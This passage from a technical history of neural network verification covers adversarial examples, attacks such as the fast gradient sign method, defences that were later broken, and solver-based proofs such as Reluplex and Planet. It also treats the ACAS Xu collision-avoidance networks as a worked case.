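If each input may change by at most $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every input with a positive weight increases by $\epsilon$ and every input with a negative weight decreases by $\epsilon$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total rise is $\epsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$.

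An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.05 and every pixel shifts by 0.1, the score can move by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. With three inputs, it can move by only 0.015.

The early aviation networks had few inputs. Zakrzewski's look-up table for fuel quantity had three, and NASA's networks for the F-15 had three to five each. Comparing them with image classifiers is slightly misleading, because a network with three inputs needs larger weights. With weights of about 13, a shift of 0.1 in all three inputs would also move its score by 3.92. But that shift would be a real change in the state of the tank, and the gauge should respond to it.

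A better comparison is between the worst shift and a random one. If every input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel. For the 784 pixels, the score typically moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, so the worst case is 28 times as large. For three inputs, it is only 1.7 times as large. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the weights, as long as they are equal. Random tests therefore come close to the worst nearby case for a small aviation network, but hardly ever for an image classifier.

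The explanation also suggested a very cheap attack on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method. It treats the network as if it were linear near $x$ and takes one step:

$$\eta = \epsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

$J$ is the training loss for parameters $\theta$ and correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction. The attack needs one gradient calculation instead of a long search.

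With $\epsilon$ = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network, whose units each return the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A shift of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so it is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by pointing out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or paper, and that people can still read the altered digits. In their photograph example, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network, by shifting each pixel by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, which is 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale for pixel values.

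Twelve networks voting together still had an error rate of 91.1% under an attack on all of them at once. Training on adversarial examples helped more, reducing the deeper network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random shifts of the same size only reduced it to 86.2%, as expected from the arithmetic above. When the improved network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

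In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, which offers a rival account, described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". In 2019, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reported a direct test. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of them. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does show that the network is not linear along that line, but it is less damaging to the basic argument that many small effects add up, because a function can pass through hundreds of pieces and still rise steadily if their slopes are similar.

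### A requirement without a specification

None of this depended on a description of what the images contained. Adversarial examples therefore interested verification researchers, who had lacked specifications for image classifiers.

In October 2015, a verification engineer described the lack of specifications for learned systems in *Verification challenges of autonomous systems*, a Foretellix blog post about self-driving cars, drones and robots. The engineer repeated the saying that "they don't have a spec, they just have a résumé". The post lists four ways to check such systems: holding back part of the data for testing, adding a conventional program that overrides bad decisions, applying formal methods, and automatically generating large numbers of simulated test scenarios. The engineer associated formal methods mainly with rule extraction and was not impressed by the results, but admitted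 a bias towards simulated testing.

The post summarizes the field using a 2003 review and never mentions adversarial examples, which had been discovered almost two years earlier. Its author disclaimed expertise in machine learning, so the post can't show what the whole profession knew, but it does suggest that some people who checked software for a living had not yet heard of adversarial examples.

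The engineer wanted to know whether a car's vision system would work at night or in fog, and whether it could tell a pedestrian from a bus with a person painted on its side. These questions are hard to turn into input-output properties because nobody has a formula for the set of all foggy street scenes or the set of all images that show a cat.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from one image. A classifier $f$ is locally robust at $x_*$ with perturbation radius $\epsilon$ if

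$$f(x) = f(x_*) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_*\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change in any single input. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, every pixel may become up to 0.1 lighter or darker, independently of the others, and the label must stay the same for all the resulting images. Researchers also use other norms. Szegedy and colleagues used Euclidean length, which allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

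To state this as an input-output property, let $X$ be the box of images around $x_*$ and let $Y$ be the set of outputs in which the score of the original label is the highest. A verifier can then check one rival label at a time. For an image with label $i$ and a rival $k$, Huchette and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_x \ f_k(x) - f_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_*\| \le \epsilon,$$

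where $f_i$ and $f_k$ are the two scores. If the maximum is negative, no image in the set can receive label $k$. If it is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the answer takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and the two classes' weights differ by 0.05 for each of the 784 pixels. An attacker can reduce the lead by at most 0.05 × 784 × $\epsilon$ = 39.2$\epsilon$, so the label is safe for any $\epsilon$ below about 0.077. At $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the attacker can reduce the lead by 3.92, which is enough to change the label as long as no pixel hits the limits of 0 and 1. A deep network has no such formula, because its slopes vary within the box.

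This property is appealing because it is easy to specify. For a cat classifier, an engineer needs only a photograph of a cat and a radius within which every image still obviously shows the same cat, and doesn't have to define what a cat is. The same kind of property can be specified for any classifier and any data set, so researchers can use it to compare their tools.

Choosing the radius still requires judgement. Meng and colleagues warn that if the radius is negligible, the result may not reflect the network's real robustness, and if it is very large, the altered image may differ so much that a different label would be reasonable. The definition also requires only that the network's label stay the same, even if it is wrong, so a classifier that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy alongside robustness.

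The mathematical form of this property was not new. In 2012, Pulina and Tacchella had already tried to prove limits on a network's output for inputs in a chosen region. Adversarial examples gave researchers a reason to care about one kind of region and many cases in which the property was false.

### Measuring robustness by linear programming

By 2016, several groups had proposed ways to make networks more robust, but they often measured success with the same attack they had trained against. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues compared this to overfitting in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), because a network might learn to resist one algorithm's adversarial examples and remain just as vulnerable to another's.

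They proposed to measure the distance itself. The pointwise robustness $\rho(f, x_*)$ is the smallest radius at which local robustness fails:

$$\rho(f, x_*) = \inf\{\epsilon \ge 0 : f \text{ is not locally robust at } x_* \text{ with radius } \epsilon\}.$$

They used $\rho$ to define two statistics for a whole data set. The adversarial frequency is the share of images for which $\rho$ is at most a chosen $\epsilon$. The adversarial severity is the average of $\rho$ over those images, so a smaller value means a more severe weakness. They set $\epsilon$ = 20 on the scale from 0 to 255.

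To calculate $\rho$ exactly, one can write the network as a set of constraints. Each layer's weighted sums are linear equations, and each ReLU adds a choice between on and off. Finding the nearest input with a different label across all these choices is generally intractable.

To avoid choosing whether each ReLU is on or off, Bastani and colleagues recorded which ones were on at $x_*$ and searched only among inputs that kept the same pattern. The network is linear in that region, so linear programming can find the nearest input there with a different label. They used the linear explanation of adversarial examples to argue that this region was a good place to search. For speed, they tried only the label with the second-highest score. They also began with a few of the constraints and added others only when a solution violated them, which cut the time for one image from more than two minutes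 to about 1.5 seconds.

The restriction means that the method can overestimate robustness. Take a network with one positive input and the score

$$s(x) = \max(0, x) + 4\max(0, x - 1),$$

which assigns label A when the score is below 2 and label B otherwise. At $x_*$ = 0.5 the second unit is off, and it stays off up to $x$ = 1. Within that region the score never exceeds 1, so the linear program finds no input with label B. But beyond $x$ = 1 the score climbs five times as fast and reaches 2 at $x$ = 1.2. The true robustness is 0.7, and the restricted search missed the example entirely.

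A distance found by this method is therefore an upper bound on $\rho$, so it can be used to disprove a network's robustness but not to prove it. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* mistakenly lists the paper among those that prove adversarial robustness.

Bastani and colleagues compared their method with the search from 2013 on LeNet, an MNIST network. They also retrained LeNet for two rounds on the adversarial examples from each method:

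| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by the 2013 search | Frequency by linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained with the 2013 search | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained with linear programming | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The original network looked more than five times as vulnerable under the new measure. Retraining with the older search seemed to remove a quarter of the weaknesses as measured by that search, but almost none as measured by linear programming. Bastani and colleagues had suspected this overfitting. Retraining with their own method reduced the weaknesses under both measures. The one-step gradient attack found only one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images at this radius, so a researcher who used only that attack might have called LeNet almost perfectly robust.

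Bastani and colleagues also tried a 23-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It classified 91.31% of the test images correctly, but its adversarial frequency was 61.5%, and the average distance to an adversarial example was 2.82 steps out of 255. Retraining lowered the frequency to 59.6%. They concluded that large networks would need new techniques.

Because the linear program can miss adversarial examples, all these frequencies are minimums. For LeNet, at least 7.15% of the test digits had an adversarial example within 20 steps of the input, and the other 92.85% may or may not have one.

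### Defences that failed

A few months later, defensive distillation, a prominent defence, failed in much the same way. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

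The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported that the protected networks were no harder to attack than ordinary ones. Distillation made the scores in the last layer much larger. The network turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, so if one class leads another by 10, the other's probability is about 0.00005, and if it leads by 100, the probability is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The gradient of these probabilities is then close to zero, so an attack that follows it makes little progress. Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores before calculating the probabilities, which keeps the same class ahead, and made two other small adjustments. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

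In August they followed this with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, on networks trained with or without distillation. Distillation had stopped researchers' existing tools from finding adversarial examples but had not removed the examples.

Researchers continued to break new defences for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on hiding useful gradients from the attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although their inventors had tried to test each one against attacks tailored to it. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so a standard set of attacks would not have been enough to expose their weaknesses. *Laundering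 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of new defences and new attacks that break them.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explained why this history was a reason to seek proofs. A defense needs to limit the worst loss an attacker could cause within the permitted radius. Any particular attack gives only a lower bound on that loss, because a better attack might cause more. Training a network to reduce the lower bound can make its output curve sharply near the training images, so that the gradient at an image points the attack in the wrong direction while the worst loss stays as high as before.

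They proposed calculating an upper bound instead. If even the upper bound is too small to change the label, no attack within the radius can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Such a bound is useful only if it is reasonably tight, and the product of AlexNet's layer norms had been far too loose.

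## Solver-based proofs and the collision-avoidance networks, 2016–2018

For a ReLU network, the upper bound that Raghunathan and colleagues wanted can in principle be exact. Once a solver fixes every unit as on or off, the network is linear, and linear constraints describe the inputs that produce that combination of states. Linear programming can then quickly find the largest and smallest outputs for each combination.

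The difficulty is the number of combinations. Bastani and colleagues had avoided it by searching only the combination that held at the original image, so they could miss adversarial examples. From 2016, several groups tried to cover all the combinations without checking each one separately.

### A network with two hidden units

Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each range from −1 to 1, and two hidden units:

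$$a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \max(0, x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose the score of the correct class leads that of its only rival by the margin

$$m = 2.5 - (a + b).$$

At the centre, where both inputs are 0, the margin is 2.5. The classifier is locally robust there with radius 1 if the margin stays positive over the whole square. Two units give four cases:

| $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ | Largest sum | Smallest margin |
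|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $2x_1$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| On | Off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Off | On | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The margin never falls below 0.5, so the answer is the same for every input in the square. Carrying ranges forward through the network would not have proved this. Each unit ranges from 0 to 2, so that method would allow a sum of 4 and a margin of −1.5. The units can't both reach 2 at once, because $a$ needs $x_2 = 1$ and $b$ needs $x_2 = -1$.

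A solver can also skip one of the four cases. If $a$ is off, the sum is $b$, which is at most 2 whether $b$ is on or off, so the solver doesn't need to split on $b$. The saving is small here, but a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ on/off combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and a verifier is useful only if it can discard nearly all of them without checking each one.

### Repairing one ReLU at a time

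In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex assigns every variable a value. If a value lies outside its limits, the algorithm changes it, adjusts other variables to keep the equations true, and repeats until every value is within its limits or no adjustment can bring an out-of-limits value back within them.

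Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its weighted sum and its output, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. It first repairs values that are out of bounds and then repairs the ReLUs whose variables are inconsistent. As in Pulina and Tacchella's tool, the solver looks for an input that violates the property.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input $x$, the hidden units $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and an output equal to their sum. They ask whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and then raises the first unit's output to 0.5 so that the sum is right again. That unit's weighted sum is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the weighted sum to 0.5 too. The weighted sum must equal the input, so $x$ becomes 0.5. The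 second unit's weighted sum becomes −0.5, which matches its output of 0. Everything now agrees, and the algorithm has found an answer without ever trying a unit as on and then as off. (The paper describes this network's output as always identical to its input. Its equations actually give the absolute value, which is the same thing for the inputs in the example.)

Repairs don't always converge like this. After repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits on it, trying the unit in one state and then in the other if the first leads to a contradiction. It also keeps tightening the limits on every variable. If the lower limit on a unit's weighted sum rises above zero, the unit must be on, and no split is needed. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to determine the states of all the others.

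Katz and colleagues proved that the algorithm's rules are sound and complete, but the proof does not cover rounding errors in their program, which used floating-point arithmetic for speed. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots (the basic step of the simplex method) and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. The researchers acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness, so their results are proofs only if rounding never changed an answer.

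### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A suspected violation is easy to check by running the network once, but no known algorithm can quickly find a violation, or rule one out, for every network. Such an algorithm would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems.

Their proof turns one of those problems, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "$A$ or $B$ or not $C$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause with alternatives $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

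$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

This gives 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. For $n$ clauses, the network adds the values of $y$, and the total reaches $n$ only if every clause is satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches $n$ could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

One detail of the printed proof needs repair. The inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof has to exclude the values in between. It adds units that compute

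$$\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

for a small $\epsilon$ and requires the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. But at $x$ = 0.5 the result is 0, which this condition allows. Requiring the result to equal $\epsilon$ instead fixes the problem, since only $x$ = 0 and $x$ = 1 give that value, and the conclusion stands.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It implies that a solver that is fast on some networks will probably be very slow on others, but a particular aircraft network may still be easy to verify.

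### From a large table to 45 small networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the FAA was developing. Two members of the team, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on the networks. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains why the system needed the networks.

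The original design stored a score for every manoeuvre in every situation on a grid, in a table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries in areas where the scores varied smoothly made the table 180 times smaller, but it still held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB. The developers wanted something under 120 MB for existing aircraft hardware, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 MB chose a different manoeuvre from the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network took up 2.4 MB.

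Seven variables describe each situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak turns to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

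The best two advisories often had nearly equal scores, so even a small error could reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better. In one comparison, this raised the share of turning advisories that the network preserved from 72–74% to 90–94%.

In simulated encounters, the network also did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. Julian and colleagues attributed this to the network's smooth output, which removed artefacts of the table's grid. For fuel gauges, Zakrzewski had treated the table as the standard and any difference from it as an error. With the collision-avoidance network, some differences were apparently improvements, so engineers needed requirements that didn't depend on the table.

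A single network took too long to evaluate, so the designers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and all 45 together take up less than 3 MB. Zakrzewski's tank example also had five inputs, so evaluating these networks on a grid would have been feasible. But his bounds also need a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the norms of so many layers would probably have given one too large to be useful.

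### Ten properties of the advisories

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have. In the version they verified, the advisory with the lowest score is the best. The times below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
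| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: the advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
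| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Far-away intruder, different network: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

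In 171 separate checks, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a violation in 36 and reached no answer in five. Property 7 covers every distance, direction, heading and speed that its network accepts. Katz and colleagues attributed Reluplex's failure on this property to the large region and the particular network.

A proof's usefulness depends heavily on the exact limits in the property. In property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and the aircraft are flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they will collide in less than a second, and even a strong turn would change the heading by under 3 degrees in that time. The proof usefully rules out an absurd advisory, but it does not cover the earlier advisories that could still have prevented the collision.

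The failures of property 2 are harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues reported that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A network that has just advised a turn may therefore keep advising one even when the intruder is more than ten miles away. This explains why clear of conflict might not be the best advisory, but it is less clear why it should ever be the worst of the five. It is also awkward that the behaviour was judged acceptable only after the solver had found it. Either the property or the networks were wrong, and the solver's result doesn't show which.

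When checking property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. This confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the team intended to retrain the network.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. Showing that aircraft following a series of advisories will avoid each other also requires a model of how the aircraft move. Other researchers had done such an analysis for a table-based controller in the ACAS X family, and Katz and colleagues hoped to combine it with their own.

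### Small changes to an encounter

The team separately tested the local robustness of one of the 45 networks. They chose five arbitrary input points and checked whether the best advisory stayed the same within five radii from 0.01 to 0.1, where the radius was the most that any input variable could change. At three points, the advisory was stable even at the largest radius. At the other two, it was stable at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

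Larger regions took much longer to verify because fewer units stay in one state across the whole region. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

The definition suits image classifiers better than it suits this system, which has to switch from one advisory to another somewhere. On that boundary even a tiny change should alter the answer. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the same team suggested limiting the change in the scores instead. If $C(x, \ell)$ is the score for advisory $\ell$, they required

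$$|C(x, \ell) - C(x_0, \ell)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \ell \text{ and every } x \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } x_0.$$

With $\delta$ fixed at 0.018, three of the five points met this requirement at $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the fourth met it at 0.02, and the fifth only at 0.03. The proof for the fifth point took more than ten and a half hours on one machine, or two and a half hours on five machines in parallel.

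They would have preferred to prove global robustness, which puts the same kind of limit on any two nearby inputs in a region. Because neither input is fixed, the solver has to handle two copies of the network at once, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and few of them stay in one state across the region. At the time, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

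*DeepSafe* (2017) also used Reluplex on one of the ACAS Xu networks. It grouped known inputs with the same advisory into clusters and checked the region around each cluster. The solver found violations in six clusters. Experts on the system confirmed that some were valid adversarial examples, but considered them borderline cases that were not especially interesting or crucial.

### Layer-by-layer search in image classifiers

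In October 2016, a few months before Reluplex appeared, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) at the University of Oxford took a different approach in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to check image classifiers far too large to give to a solver as one formula. Their tool, DLV, searches a finite set of changes to an image, then repeats the search in the hidden layers, one layer at a time. The SMT solver Z3 chooses the steps in each layer so that they cover the steps in the layer before.

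A small network with two inputs shows why DLV searches beyond the input layer. The network classified points as above or below a curve. DLV started from one point and tried the eight neighbours one unit away. The network gave all nine points the same label, although the curve crossed the square they marked out. DLV then varied two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer, using steps that corresponded to different positions in the input square, and found a point with the other label.

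For images, Huang and colleagues argued that checking a finite set is reasonable because pixels take only whole-number values. There are still far too many possible images to check them all, so they varied only the units whose values were furthest from the layer's average.

This let them work with networks as large as VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights. DLV changed VGG16's answer for one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 values in the second layer. For another sign, it found no misclassification with up to 20,000 changes and reported the network safe. But the layer has about 3.2 million values, so the search allowed only 0.6% of them to change.

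Huang and colleagues wrote that their method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists for the given region and set of changes, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the claim. The guarantee depends on steps so small that no label can change and change back between neighbouring points, which Huang's team conceded are not practical to compute. They also loosened the condition linking one layer's steps to the next layer's, because the exact version led to tiny steps and too much computation.

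Katz and colleagues objected that when DLV finds no misclassification, the result holds only if the finite set of points properly represents the infinite region, whereas Reluplex covers every point in the region. Huang and colleagues replied that the benefits of treating the space as continuous were not yet clear, and doubted that Reluplex could scale from 300 ReLUs to their MNIST network, which by their count had 630,016. Both criticisms seem fair. The argument that pixels take only whole-number values is sound for the input layer, but in most of the image experiments DLV changed hidden units in steps of 1, and hidden units can take any value in between. The misclassified images it found are real, but a search of a large network that found none was closer to a thorough test than to a proof.

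### Straight lines around a ReLU

Ehlers (2017), at the University of Bremen, kept the exact treatment of ReLUs but gave the solver a better view of the network as a whole. His *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* starts by enclosing each ReLU in a triangle. If $c$ is the weighted sum, $d$ is the output, and $c$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

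$$d \ge 0, \qquad d \ge c, \qquad d \le \frac{u(c - l)}{u - l}.$$

These constraints are linear, so one linear program can approximate the entire network without choosing any states. In the two-unit example, both weighted sums range from −2 to 2. The third constraint limits $a$ to $(x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$ and $b$ to $(x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$, so their sum is at most $x_1 + 2$, which can reach 3. This bound is tighter than the 4 from separate ranges, but still above 2.5.

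Ehlers then adds the violation itself as a constraint. Suppose some input makes the sum at least 2.5. Then $x_1$ must be at least 0.5, which means that neither weighted sum can be below −0.5. Redrawing the triangles with this new limit gives

$$a + b \le 0.8(x_1 + x_2) + 0.4 + 0.8(x_1 - x_2) + 0.4 = 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \le 2.4.$$

This contradiction of the assumption proves that the classifier is robust, without splitting any ReLUs. The reasoning resembles the backward phase of Thrun's method, except that the linear program covers all the layers together.

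When tightening isn't enough, Ehlers's tool, Planet, searches through the units' possible states. A SAT solver, which handles true-or-false choices, picks a state for one unit after another, and linear programming checks whether the choices so far are compatible. If they conflict, Planet identifies the few responsible and rules out that combination for the rest of the search. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that Planet's approximation is tighter than Reluplex's, but that Planet has no rule for which units to split first.

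Planet also accepts max-pooling units, which return the largest of several inputs and are common in image networks. Ehlers tested it on a simplified MNIST network with 784 inputs and 95% accuracy. The network had 18 ReLUs and 48 max-pooling units with 16 possible states each, giving $2^{210}$ combinations in total (the paper gives $2^{162}$, an arithmetic error).

Planet took 1 minute and 47 seconds to prove that changing each pixel in an image of a 3 by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4. With a limit of 12%, it ran for four hours without an answer. The 8% proof does not cover the other eight wrong labels, and Ehlers kept the pixels near the edge fixed. In another test, he limited the difference in noise between neighbouring pixels to 5%, which allows smooth stains but not isolated specks. Planet proved in about nine minutes that no such noise could make the network classify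 the 3 as a 4.

He also asked whether any image at all would make the score for 2 exceed every other score by a given amount:

| Required lead | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Found an image | 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| 30 | Found an image | 32 minutes 35 seconds |
| 35 | None | Stopped after 4 hours |
| 50 | Proved that no such image exists | 4 minutes 41 seconds |

Questions about leads far from the largest possible one were easy. The solver can easily find a lead of 20 or rule out a lead of 50, but near the maximum it has to separate many combinations that almost work. The ACAS Xu robustness tests showed some of the same pattern, since the slowest proof was for the point that only just met its limit.

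### Switches that are either 0 or 1

Another option is to give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a switch $z$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. In a slightly condensed form, the constraints that Katz and colleagues used for $y = \max(0, x)$ are

$$y \ge 0, \qquad |x - y| \le M(1 - z), \qquad y \le Mz, \qquad x \le Mz,$$

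where $M$ is a very large number. If $z$ = 1, the second constraint forces $y = x$. If $z$ = 0, the last two force $y$ = 0 and $x \le 0$, and the large $M$ makes the second one harmless.

They ran the commercial solver Gurobi on this encoding, along with four general SMT solvers, on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi answered three of them in a second each and timed out after four hours on the rest. Two of the SMT solvers answered two questions each, and the other two answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each.

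This comparison is only limited evidence against mixed-integer methods. In all eight cases the requested input existed, so the test measured how quickly a solver finds an example, not how quickly it proves that none exists. The encoding also put Gurobi at a disadvantage. A mixed-integer solver begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. With $M$ = 1,000 and $z$ = 0.5, a unit whose weighted sum is 0 could have an output of 500, so the solver's first estimate is too loose to be useful. In the two-unit example, $M$ = 2 would be large enough, and the upper limit on each unit's output would then be exactly the sloping side of Ehlers's triangle.

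Ehlers's own experiments support this. He trained a network to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide, and generated 500 robustness questions about it. Gurobi was impractically slow with only the basic encoding, but with his linear constraints added, it was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) extended the approach, verifying networks that Raghunathan and other researchers had supplied.

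The sizes that these methods handled are hard to compare directly, because their results covered different things:

| Method | Network | What a clean result covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | Every input in the region |
| Planet | 784 inputs, 18 ReLUs, 48 max-pooling units | Every image in the set, for one wrong label |
| Gurobi with Ehlers's constraints | 6 inputs, 21 ReLUs and a max-pooling layer | Every input in the region |
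| Layer-by-layer search | VGG16, 138 million weights | Selected hidden values, in fixed steps |

The first three also relied on floating-point arithmetic. The largest network these exact methods handled had only a few hundred ReLUs, though still more than ten times the 20 or so hidden units researchers could manage in 2012.

### An aviation problem again

*Reluplex* belongs to both aviation research and the study of adversarial examples, although the usual account has researchers starting with aircraft and turning to adversarial examples after 2013. Katz and colleagues cited the 2013 discovery as a reason to distrust networks and included robustness among their tests. But their main test case was an aircraft system, and most of the properties they checked concerned when it should advise a turn. They wanted proofs because 1.5 million simulated encounters could not show that a network had no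 faults between the tested points. Katz's coauthors Julian and Kochenderfer worked in Stanford's aeronautics department, and the team thanked an FAA employee for his comments.

Like the designers of NASA's F-15 controller, the developers of ACAS Xu had a table that took up too much memory and replaced it with a static network. But the paper did not directly continue the earlier aviation research. It builds on Pulina and Tacchella's work and discusses Bastani and Huang, but cites neither Zakrzewski nor Schumann.

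Researchers with no particular interest in aircraft then began using the networks as a test case. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) calls ACAS Xu a well-known standard benchmark for formal verification. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, still cites the ACAS Xu results as evidence that Reluplex can work on real networks.

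## Larger networks, looser bounds and common benchmarks, 2017–2026

The exact solvers of 2017 could verify networks with a few hundred ReLUs, while ordinary image classifiers have many thousands. For networks of that size, researchers turned to bounds that are quick to compute but can be too loose to prove a true property. Much of the later work tightened these bounds where a proof required it. Some researchers instead trained networks so that loose bounds would be enough to verify them.

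### Intervals and straight lines

Take again the network with hidden units $a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $b = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the correct class leads by $2.5 - (a + b)$. The exact solution gave a smallest margin of 0.5, so the classifier is robust. Two cheaper methods fail to prove this:

| Method | Largest $a + b$ | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 |
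| Linear (triangle) relaxation | 3 | −0.5 |
| Exact | 2 | 0.5 |

The interval method, now usually called interval bound propagation, computes a range of possible values for each unit, working forward through the network as Thrun did in his forward phase. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It fails here because the ranges don't show which input produces each value, so the method must allow for both units reaching 2 at once.

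The triangles keep some of this information, because their sloping sides are formulas in $x_1$ and $x_2$, and adding the two cancels $x_2$.

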